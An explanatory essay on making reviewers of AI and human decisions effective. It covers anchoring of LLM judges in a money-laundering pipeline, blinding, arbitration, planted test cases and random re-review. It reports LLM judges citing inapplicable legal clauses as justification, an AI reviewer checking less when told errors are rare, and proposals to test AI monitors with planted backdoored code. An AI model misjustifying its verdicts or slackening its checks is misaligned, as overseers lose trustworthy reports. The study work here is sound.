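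Some AI reviewers have to see other reviewers' conclusions, because their task is to weigh them. At scientific conferences, for example, someone must turn several reviews of a paper into one summary and a decision. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each review counted towards the decision for 50 papers. The first review's weight was 0.255 when GPT-4o made the decision and 0.193 when human committees did.

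With so few papers, this difference could be partly due to chance. Repeating the task with the reviews in a different order would be a better test. Chen and colleagues propose adding the reviews one at a time and resolving conflicts along the way. Their method still builds its first draft from the first review alone, so it seems poorly suited to preventing that review from dominating.

A more recent design keeps the first judgements separate and brings them together only when they differ. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each labelled what had happened in 249 attempts at a programming task, without seeing one another's labels. They agreed completely on 104 attempts. The other 145 went to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, which received the judges' answers under pseudonyms. It was instructed not to count votes or defer to any particular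 judge.

This design is weakest on the 104 cases where the judges agreed, because the fourth model does not review them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges made such similar mistakes that their votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones. If three judges share mistakes to the same extent, some of their unanimous answers will be wrong, and a system that reviews only disagreements will approve them all.

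## A money-laundering pipeline in which the score was hidden from the judge

A language-model judge that copies an earlier score does harm only if its verdict affects what happens next. This can be hard to tell in a long pipeline, because the part that writes the explanation may not be the part that decided the outcome. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took apart a pipeline that looks for money laundering in Bitcoin payments to find out which part decided the outcome.

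Banks already use AI for similar work. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents halve the time spent researching fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, 2026).

### The parts of the pipeline

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Detector | Gives each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1 |
| Investigator | A language-model agent that looks up the wallets and transactions connected to it |
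| Retriever | Finds clauses that might apply in six regulatory documents |
| Judge | A language model that reads the score, the evidence and the clauses, and decides whether to flag the transaction |
| Gate | A further language-model check that cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses don't support it |
| Wallet rule | Flags the transaction if any connected wallet has a risk score of 0.90 or more, whatever the judge decided |

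The wallet scores come from a separate model, and the investigator sees both kinds of score.

The payments came from Elliptic++, a public dataset that Elmougy and Liu introduced in *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* (2023). It contains 203,769 transactions, of which 2% are labelled illicit, 21% licit and the rest unknown. A wallet is labelled illicit if it took part in even one illicit transaction, so an innocent payment can involve a wallet with that label.

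Most of the numbers that describe a transaction have no names. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) attributes this to intellectual property concerns. The judge therefore had little it could read the way a claims handler reads a plumber's bill.

Chaughule and colleagues ran most of their tests on 120 transactions. Forty involved an illicit wallet, but only eight of these were illicit themselves. The other 80 were licit controls, half with high risk scores and half with low ones.

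### Finding the part that decided

The simplest test is to switch off one part and rerun the case. If the flag disappears, that part was necessary. But if the judge and the wallet rule would each have flagged the payment on its own, switching off either one leaves the flag in place, so neither seems to matter.

Chaughule and colleagues therefore ran every combination of the judge, the gate and the rule on the same stored evidence. To switch a part off, they replaced its output with a neutral one, so that the judge abstained, the gate let every flag through, or the rule never fired. They then used the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide credit for the joint result among the three parts.

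Suppose the judge flags a payment, the gate cancels that flag, and the wallet rule flags the payment anyway. We start with all three parts off and switch them on one at a time. A part gets +1 if switching it on makes a flag appear and −1 if it makes one disappear. There are six possible orders:

| Order of switching on | Judge | Gate | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, gate, rule | +1 | −1 | +1 |
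| Judge, rule, gate | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, judge, rule | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Gate, rule, judge | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Rule, judge, gate | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Rule, gate, judge | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | +1/3 | −1/6 | +5/6 |

The averages add up to 1, the number of flags the full pipeline produced. The judge gets some credit because its flag would have counted without the gate.

Over the 120 transactions, the full pipeline raised a flag 58.7% of the time. The wallet rule accounted for 55.4 percentage points of that rate, or about 94% of it. The judge added 11.9 points and the gate subtracted 8.7, offsetting most of the judge's contribution. All of the judge's contribution came from the licit controls, where every flag was a false alarm.

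The rule was also inaccurate. Judging by the figures, it flagged 27 of the 32 licit transactions that involved an illicit wallet, but only four of the eight illicit ones. The wallet model behind it had an F1 of 0.28 for illicit wallets. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of illicit wallets a model finds with the share of the wallets it flags that are illicit.) Higher published figures for this dataset may be misleading. Liang and colleagues found that another model's F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.291 when it could no longer use information from after the moment of prediction.

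In the first runs, the server silently cut off prompts that were too long. The judge hardly worked as a result, but nothing in the pipeline's output showed this. When Chaughule and colleagues recreated the problem, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases. The pipeline still flagged about 58% of transactions, almost the same as with a working judge, because the rule didn't depend on the judge's verdict.

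Two other published systems had a similar weakness. RiskTagger uses a language model to grade how suspicious cryptocurrency addresses are, but its code turns every grade into the same label. Rerunning identical inputs changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses and the final label for at most two. OCR-APT uses a language model to write reports on possible cyberattacks that a detector flags. Given 8 malicious and 18 harmless cases, the model reported all 26 as attacks. Chaughule and colleagues tested both systems with a small model instead of the original ones, so the systems may do better as originally built.

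*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes open-source software that also reruns single steps of an agent's work to find the one that caused a failure. Both methods need a complete record of the case and parts that can be rerun from the same starting point. An insurer could test its AI checker this way, but a claims handler who has already seen the plumber's bill can't judge the claim again as if they hadn't.

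### Changing only the score

To test the judge by itself, Chaughule and colleagues switched off the gate and the rule. They gave four models the same evidence twice, once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. Some cases came from real Bitcoin transactions, and others were written descriptions of possible laundering, with readable facts and real legal clauses.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model flagged a case when the score was high:

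| Judge | Written cases, pipeline's prompt | Written cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin, pipeline's prompt | Bitcoin, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the pipeline's judge) | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |

With the pipeline's own prompt, the judge changed its verdict on nearly every case when only the score changed. Much of this was because the prompt instructed the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score. The neutral prompt, which called the score an uncertain estimate, roughly halved the effect. The remaining effect is still large, and it fits the anchoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues found in single judges.

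Following the score may have been sensible on the Bitcoin cases. If we pick one illicit and one licit transaction at random, the detector gives the illicit one the higher score 87% of the time. This makes its AUC (area under the curve) 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A judge looking at unnamed numbers has no obvious way to do better. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5 14B avoided the score's influence only by never flagging anything.

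The pipeline's judge had less reason to defer to the score in the written cases, where the facts were clear. Yet when a case that plainly broke the rules had a low score, or an innocent one had a high score, the judge followed the wrong score in 96% of calls. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 16% and Qwen2.5 14B in 42%. Chaughule and colleagues wrote these cases themselves, and some of the guilty ones closely match the wording of the law, so real cases would probably be harder for all the models.

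All four models date from 2024, and today's best models would probably handle the written cases better. They may not do much better on the Bitcoin data, because it contains no written account for a model to read. The largest of the four followed the score every time on that data, under both prompts.

The judge's legal citations were also falsely reassuring. Chaughule and colleagues hid the score and replaced each written case's clauses with ones that didn't apply. The judge still flagged 90% of the guilty cases, down from 100%. In 50 of its 123 flags with the wrong clauses, it quoted one of those clauses word for word as the reason. The pipeline's citation check passed every such quotation because it tests only whether the words appear in the retrieved text. A manager who sees an exact quotation from the regulations might reasonably think somebody has checked whether it applies.

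In the full pipeline, the judge's deference to the score had little effect on the final flags. Changing the score shown to the judge moved the flag rate by only 3.7 percentage points, because the gate rejected most of the judge's flags and the wallet rule decided most cases.

### Hiding the score from the judge

Chaughule and colleagues then redesigned the pipeline. They removed every score from the judge's prompt and ran the wallet rule separately. If the judge and the rule disagreed, or the gate didn't support the judge's flag, the case went to a person.

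Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 120 transactions when the score was hidden. It had earlier cleared low-scoring payments only by reading the score. A person would have had to look at every case, as they would with no AI reviewer.

The redesigned pipeline did better with Qwen2.5 14B, sending all eight illicit transactions to a person, compared with 45% before. It also sent 73% of the licit controls, up from 57%. Eight cases are too few to establish what share of illicit transactions it would catch, since a pipeline that caught only 70% would still catch all eight about 6% of the time.

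Oddly, Qwen flagged 72% of the licit controls with high scores but only 37% of those with low scores, even though it couldn't see the scores.

The judge could have inferred the hidden score from the evidence. Chaughule and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess whether a control had a high or low score. It used only outward features of the investigation, such as how many wallets the investigator looked up, how many tool errors it encountered and whether it ran out of steps. The classifier's AUC was 0.80, meaning it ranked a high-scoring case above a low-scoring one in four out of five pairs. When the researchers shuffled the high and low labels, the AUC was 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

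Their explanation is that the investigator had seen the score and investigated accordingly. The same thing could easily happen at an insurer. An employee who knows that a claim has a high risk score might ring the plumber three times and photograph the kitchen. A checker who later reads the file without the score can guess from the three phone calls that it was high.

The AUC alone doesn't prove this explanation. High-scoring transactions may involve more wallets, in which case an investigator who had never seen the score would also make more lookups. Chaughule and colleagues could have tested this by repeating the investigations without the score and checking whether the AUC fell, but they did not.

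The score also affected which clauses the judge received. In the written cases, the retriever's search queries depended on the score and found only 14% of the clauses specific to each case, compared with 52% for queries based on the facts.

### Starting the blinding earlier

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) provides better evidence that an early verdict changes what an investigator collects. Xiao and Yu gave AI agents questions about fictional people and events, along with a small collection of documents to search. Sometimes the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, while the question and documents stayed the same.

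The wrong suggestion lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5 percentage points. The main problem was in the search, because the share of runs in which Luna found any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern. Qwen3-Next usually still found these documents but opened them less often. Three other models mostly opened the documents and still gave more wrong answers.

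A reviewer who joined after Luna had finished would often have received a file with no evidence against the wrong answer, so hiding the suggestion from that reviewer would have been too late to help.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, however, were about as accurate with the wrong suggestion as without it. The search tool may explain part of Luna's result. It matches keywords, so an agent that searches for the suggested name will mostly find documents that mention that name.

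Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading theory had mixed results. It raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax opened more opposing documents. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory. Leaving out the suggestion is again the safer choice.

Another of their experiments suggests that handing over a work log is risky too. Most of the models were less likely to change their approach after a history of searches that led nowhere than after an equally long neutral history. Whether the user described the earlier work as the agent's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference. If an insurer replaces its AI investigator but passes on the old notes, the replacement may continue in the same wrong direction, even though it made none of the earlier decisions.

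Blinding therefore has to begin before anyone collects evidence, much as an examiner using linear sequential unmasking starts with only the crime-scene print. In a money-laundering pipeline, the investigator would get the transaction without its score and run a standard set of lookups. The retriever would use the facts to search for clauses.

Often, though, the score is the reason for an investigation. If a bank investigates only transactions that score above 0.70, an investigator knows that every case scored above 0.70. To hide the score, the bank would have to mix in some low-scoring transactions, like the decoys in blind fingerprint verification. Investigating these costs little with an AI but a lot with a person, so a bank might reserve fully blind human investigations for serious steps such as freezing an account.

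A classifier like the one that guessed the score band can also test other pipelines. If it predicts a hidden verdict from the file better than chance, the reviewer may be able to as well. The bank should then compare these files with ones from investigators who never saw the verdict, because differences between the cases themselves may explain the result.

Hiding the score from the judge would not have fixed this pipeline. On 74 new transactions that the detector had cleared, the original design flagged 12 of the 26 illicit ones (46%) and 18 of the 48 licit ones (38%), a difference that could easily be chance. Every flag came from the wallet rule. A simple statistical model that used ten facts about how transactions and wallets were connected caught 38% of illicit transactions while flagging only 12% of licit ones. It learned from only 56 illicit examples, so it needs further testing, but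 its results suggest that the useful information was in the connections and that the judge wasn't getting it in a form it could use.

### Sending disagreements to people

Having people settle disagreements, the other half of the redesign, has had a much larger test in British breast screening. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women to compare two versions of the process, one using the decisions of the two people who originally read each mammogram and one in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. Pairs of human readers then settled the cases that needed it, a step called arbitration.

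Arbitrations rose by 53% with the AI, and by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. The AI still saved work because it halved ordinary readings. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading. The saving depends on how often the AI and people disagree. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers disagreed with an AI first reader about 20% of the time and with a human one about 7% of the time.

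The arbiters were good at removing false alarms. The first reader or the AI had wanted to recall 11.8% of the women without cancer for more tests, and arbitration reduced this to 3.2%. But the arbiters also overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it. Most of these cancers were found only after the screening, through symptoms or at the next screening three years later, so they were probably hard to see.

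The cancer's location was on record for 84 of the women. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbiters had good reason to reject what it showed them. In the other 48, Google's AI had correctly marked at least one cancer that the first reader had missed, but the two arbiters on each case still decided against a recall. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations from the AI might have persuaded them.

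Arbiters in a money-laundering pipeline would have a harder job if they had only the same unnamed numbers. They need some way to find out more, such as asking the customer what the payment was for.

Giving the disagreements to another AI instead would save money, but small models seem poorly suited to the task. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters as investigators of possible cyberattacks. The models escalated too many cases in which uncorrupted tools merely disagreed, and they followed the majority when most tools were giving corrupted results.

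People also see only the cases the pipeline sends them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that sending uncertain cases to a specialist works only if the first judge recognises them as uncertain. In the redesigned pipeline, an illicit payment that neither the judge nor the wallet rule flags never reaches a person.

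## Planted test cases in airport screening and forensic laboratories

A missed error usually leaves no trace. If nobody flags an illicit payment, the bank's records look the same whether its reviewers were careful or inattentive. Planted test cases can show how careful reviewers are. Airports have tested X-ray screeners this way for more than twenty years, and a forensic laboratory in Houston does it with fake evidence.

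### How airports plant threats

Threat Image Projection is software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce the software and hoped it would make screeners more diligent.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of threat image projection at a European airport. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each, mostly of bombs, and every object was photographed from four angles. It replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The software added a randomly chosen threat image, at a random position, to the scans of 2.9% of bags, which is within the usual range of 1% to 4%.

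A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software had added a fake one to the X-ray image. If it had, the fake threat disappears and the screener examines the bag again, because it could also contain a real weapon. If it hadn't, somebody inspects the bag. Screeners also get a message when they miss a fake threat (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). European Union rules require extra training for anyone who catches too few fake threats, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

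### Why people miss rare errors

Without the projected threats, a screener would hardly ever see a bomb, and people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated baggage for targets and varied how many bags contained one. When the share fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

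They might be paying less attention, or they might have become more reluctant to report what they see. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell threats from harmless objects) from her threshold (how suspicious something has to look before she reports it). Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a screener catches 90% of threats and wrongly stops 10% of harmless bags, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. If she grows more reluctant to stop bags, she might catch 70% of threats and wrongly stop 2% of harmless bags. Her d′ is still about 2.6, but she now misses three times as many threats.

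The evidence mostly suggests that people miss rare targets because they raise their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity hardly changed. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. The calculation also can't fully separate reluctance to report a threat from giving up early, since someone who stops searching sooner will also make fewer reports, both correct and mistaken.

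A break helps a tired reviewer, but one whose threshold for objecting has risen needs a reason to expect errors, or instructions that treat a miss as worse than a needless objection. Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly disappointed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had not looked at.

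Feedback can even make the problem worse. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the threshold rose more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. Airport software avoids this by giving no feedback when a screener correctly clears an ordinary bag. An insurer should similarly tell its checker when she catches or misses an error, but not when she approves a good claim.

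### Whether planted targets improve detection

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a search for rare guns and knives with a short burst of images, half of which contained a weapon. People received feedback only during the burst, and the burst reduced the share of rare weapons they missed.

Becker and colleagues compared showing planted targets in a burst with scattering them through the work. In their experiment, 102 students each looked for a letter T among Ls in two blocks of 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. One block also had 50 extra images with feedback. Some students saw the extra images in a burst, with a T in half of them, and others saw them one at a time throughout the block, always with a T. Both methods improved detection on the ordinary images by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

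The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When another group searched for either a T or an O and every planted target was a T, the students found more Ts but no more Os. In a third experiment, planted targets raised the share of targets found from 68% to 76%. Eye tracking showed that students did not look at more letters but looked first at those resembling the target planted most often, which may explain why the earlier group found no more Os. An insurer that plants only wrong addresses may therefore make its checkers better at catching wrong addresses but not inflated bills.

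Planted targets also helped when students received no feedback on them, which suggests that they work mainly by making targets seem more common. Students who got feedback were more accurate overall (75% versus 68%), but the gap was not detectably different in the block without planted targets, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Becker and colleagues planted a target in 17% to 25% of the images in a block, while airports plant one in only 1% to 4%, so their results don't show that the lower rate has the same effect. They do cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted Threat Image Projection compared with airports that had not. That is encouraging, although airports that adopt new software may also be improving their training. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity beyond what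 two readers achieved.

### What the scores reveal about real threats

Planted threats can show when attention fades, much as the dangerous commands did in Anthropic's coding sessions. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, cites an airport study in which detection of projected threats fell after ten minutes when workload was high. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position after about 20 minutes.

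Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on projected threats with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people put real prohibited items in their baggage and tried to get them past the screeners. The screeners found 79% of these items. Those who were better at catching projected threats were also better at catching real ones. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, which would mean a detection rate of about 85% instead of the typical 79%.

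Screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so someone who scores 90% on projected threats wouldn't necessarily find 90% of smuggled weapons. The covert tests may have been harder, and some projected threats are easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for bags.

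Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons. At the airport in the Buser study, the average score rose over four years to around 90%. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the pictures, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Some systems avoid the flaws by showing an X-ray of a complete bag with a weapon packed inside. Staff can avoid similar flaws in a planted insurance claim by writing the whole file from scratch instead of altering one number in a real one.

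High scores also make it hard to compare individuals. Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected threats a screener must see before the airport can fairly require that person to retrain. The number rose from 159 in the first half-year to 324 in the last, because by then nearly everyone scored well. 82% of screeners had not seen that many. With threats projected into 2.9% of bags, a screener would have to check about 11,000 bags to see 324. At the same rate, a claims checker who handles 100 files a day would need more than five months to see as many planted errors, so an insurer would get useful results for a whole team long before it could fairly judge one person.

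### Mock cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center tests blood, drugs, guns, fingerprints and DNA, mainly for the city's police. In September 2015 it began blind quality control, in which mock cases enter the ordinary workflow and analysts don't know which cases are mock. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the work of preparing them. Quality staff invent a suspect with an online name generator, choose a real street address and submit the request in the name of a police officer who has agreed to it. They buy blood with a known alcohol content, leave their own fingerprints on crowbars and use drugs that the police were about to destroy. By 2018 the target was one mock case for every 20 real ones.

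By the end of that year, the laboratory had submitted 973 cases and analysts had completed 901, all satisfactorily. If we treat these as 901 independent tests, the true rate of unsatisfactory results is unlikely to be above about 0.3%, at least for cases as hard as these.

Analysts recognised 51 of the planted cases as fakes, 31 of them in the drugs section. They noticed clues such as handwriting too neat for a police officer and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would hold it. One examiner correctly suspected a gun because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The laboratory gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who identifies a mock case and explains how, and charges $1 for a wrong guess. It uses the explanations to make better fakes, and quality staff now fill in some forms with their non-dominant hand.

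The perfect record partly reflects what counted as satisfactory. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they called 40.3% of all comparisons inconclusive, including 74% of those between items from different guns. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so caution was right in many of these comparisons. Still, counting only wrong answers would give a perfect score to an examiner who never reached a conclusion, or to a claims checker who referred every difficult file to her manager and got the easy ones right.

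Two examiners had agreed on each of those results, so the results don't show how often one would have caught the other's mistake. The laboratory also runs blind verifications of firearms examinations. The two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of the first 40 and settled all eight by discussion, so a list of formal disputes would have been empty. Wieners's unit at the FBI also recorded no formal disputes, but its verifiers knew the first verdict, so there may have been fewer disagreements to discuss.

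In one mock case, a ticked box on a form requested fingerprint work on drug packaging. A supervisor was supposed to notice the tick, and the analyst was supposed to check that the supervisor had, but both missed it. The laboratory responded by adding a third person to look for ticks, which could encourage social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task.

Supplies for the mock cases cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all for blood samples. The laboratory spent about $28,000 that year on the tests that accreditation requires, which analysts know are tests. Staff time is the larger expense, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory needs at least two full-time people. They cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on blind samples than on declared ones, which suggests that declared tests overstate laboratories' accuracy.

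Houston had no comparison group, so its results show how well analysts performed but not whether the mock cases made them more careful.

### Planted errors in AI output

In most experiments with AI output, people missed more than half of the planted errors. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

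Experts did somewhat better in *EduPanel* (2026), where they checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors (29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Catching an error didn't always change their own view, and they revised their ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

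A reviewer's confidence also doesn't show that they have checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks, and some of its work contained defects that produced no visible failure. People often missed these defects but were very confident, because they had run only generic checks or had misread evidence of the defect. The effort needed to object also affects review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. If a claims checker has to fill in a long form to object but can approve with one click, her results on planted errors will partly reflect her willingness to fill in the form.

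AI reviewers can also check less when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check drafts containing planted wrong figures, using a tool that looked up one line of a company's accounts at a time. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the model made about seven fewer lookups per draft. It missed errors only in lines it had not looked up, so the cause was reduced effort rather than a higher threshold for flagging errors. Requiring a fixed number of lookups would be a simple remedy.

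Planted errors can also show which AI reviewers complement each other. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms.

All these studies planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch them. None compared people who regularly receive planted errors with people who don't, so the case for planting errors to keep reviewers of AI output alert still rests on evidence from airport screening and letter searches.

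Planted test cases may matter most at the companies that develop AI agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that these companies plant flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor, in the work their agents do internally and report what share passes both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Researchers have tested the monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. At Anthropic, the reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week. If one in 20 of these were a planted case, collecting 100 results would take about 40 weeks.

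Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain that to be informative, such a test should include clean cases as well as flawed ones, and people should take it both with and without their usual automated checker. An insurer could adapt this by planting similar errors in claims with and without the handler's tick. If the human checker catches 80% of the errors without the tick and 60% with it, the handler's approval is weakening her review. The insurer would miss this if every planted claim arrived without a tick.

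Testing people without the software can also reveal lost skill. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy at several hospitals. In procedures done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed, but an organisation that tests its reviewers only with the AI switched on would not see such a decline.

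### False alarms, trust and extra work

A reviewer who expects planted errors may start objecting to good work. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their task was telling a T from an L, which is easy. In harder tasks, a lower threshold for objecting causes some increase in false alarms. Gan and Gan calculate that a hypothetical team that catches 21.5% of errors could catch 50.6%, with no gain in skill, if it let its false alarms rise from 5% to 20%. Airports that project threats onto real bags can't easily measure this trade-off, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. An insurer can measure it by planting some valid claims that look odd.

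Staff may also resent being tricked, especially if a missed fake can cost them money. Houston told its analysts about the programme, rewarded them for spotting fakes and used failures to rewrite procedures. It charges them $1 for a wrong guess, which discourages them from dismissing every strange case as a test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airport screeners said that projected threats made the job more engaging.

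Fake cases can also do harm if they are processed as real ones. Houston kept its mock fingerprints out of the state and federal databases, and the command in Anthropic's experiment could not run. An insurer would need software that stops a planted claim before anyone pays it.

Planting test cases can add little work. In the insurance example, the checker receives 9,125 claims, of which 100 are wrong. Planting 274 more wrong ones adds 3% to her work and raises the share of wrong claims from 1.1% to 4%. If she then caught eight more of the 100 real errors, as the students in the eye-tracking experiment would have, each additional catch would take about 34 extra reviews. That is fewer than the 91 claims she already reads per real error, but the estimate is optimistic because the students saw a much higher proportion of planted targets. It also assumes that the planted errors resemble the real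 ones. The insurer can copy past mistakes, but it has to recheck real claims to find kinds of fraud nobody there has thought of.

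## Sending a random share of approved decisions to a fresh reviewer

Planted test cases reveal only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. To look for other kinds, an organisation has to recheck real decisions, and the simplest way to choose them is at random. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a version of this, auditing a sample of reviewers' agreements for rubber-stamping, among the known remedies for weak human oversight. The evidence that it works is mostly indirect.

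### How the procedure works

At the insurer, software would randomly select 5% of approved claims, just after the handler approves them and before the insurer pays. If the handler knew beforehand which claims would be reviewed again, he could be careful only with those. The software would hold payment on the selected claims and send the photographs and the plumber's bill to a reviewer in another office, without the handler's verdict. It should also send some rejected claims, like the decoys in blind fingerprint verification, so that the reviewer can't assume every claim was approved.

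The new reviewer should have no stake in the claim. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits in which staff at AI companies explain AI-written work to an independent auditor. Anyone who helped produce or supervise the work can't audit it. Auditors may drop a case they chose themselves if it looks fine, but they must complete any case drawn at random. If they could drop those too, the dull cases would disappear and the sample would no longer represent all the work.

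When the two reviewers disagree, somebody has to find out who is right. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system of GPT-based agents that collects research papers, and a Claude-based agent that audits their decisions. The auditor agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full-paper review. But the disagreements over full papers arose because the auditor couldn't open the text, so they don't show that the GPT-based agents were wrong. If the handler turns out to be wrong, the insurer should tell him.

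Ordinary software, not an AI agent, should randomly choose which decisions go to a fresh reviewer. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four language models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random. Out of 1,008 requests, three of the models sent four, two and none. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, sent nine, which looks about right. But in a second batch of 1,008 it sent 17, all from the 18 requests whose ID numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who noticed this pattern could have predicted nearly every choice.

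When Ezaki and colleagues supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly. Only six of those numbers required a review, so the test provides little evidence of how reliably the models would act on rare draws over a longer period.

### How many errors it catches

Suppose the insurer's staff have approved 10,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. A fresh reviewer who checks a random 5% will see 500 claims, about five of them wrong. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the insurer stops about four bad payments and still makes the other 96 or so.

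Catching errors is a poor reason to choose claims at random. Finding one error takes 125 reviews on average. If that is worth the cost, the insurer should re-review every claim, and if it isn't, the insurer should review the kinds of claims where errors are more common.

### What it measures

A random sample is much better for estimating how many errors get through. If the fresh reviewer finds four errors in 500 claims, the rate of errors that this reviewer can detect is probably between 0.2% and 2%. After allowing for the 20% of errors that the reviewer misses, that means roughly 30 to 250 of the 10,000 claims are wrong.

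If the reviewer finds no errors at all, the rate could still be above zero. The highest plausible rate is the one at which 500 clean claims in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/500 = 0.6%

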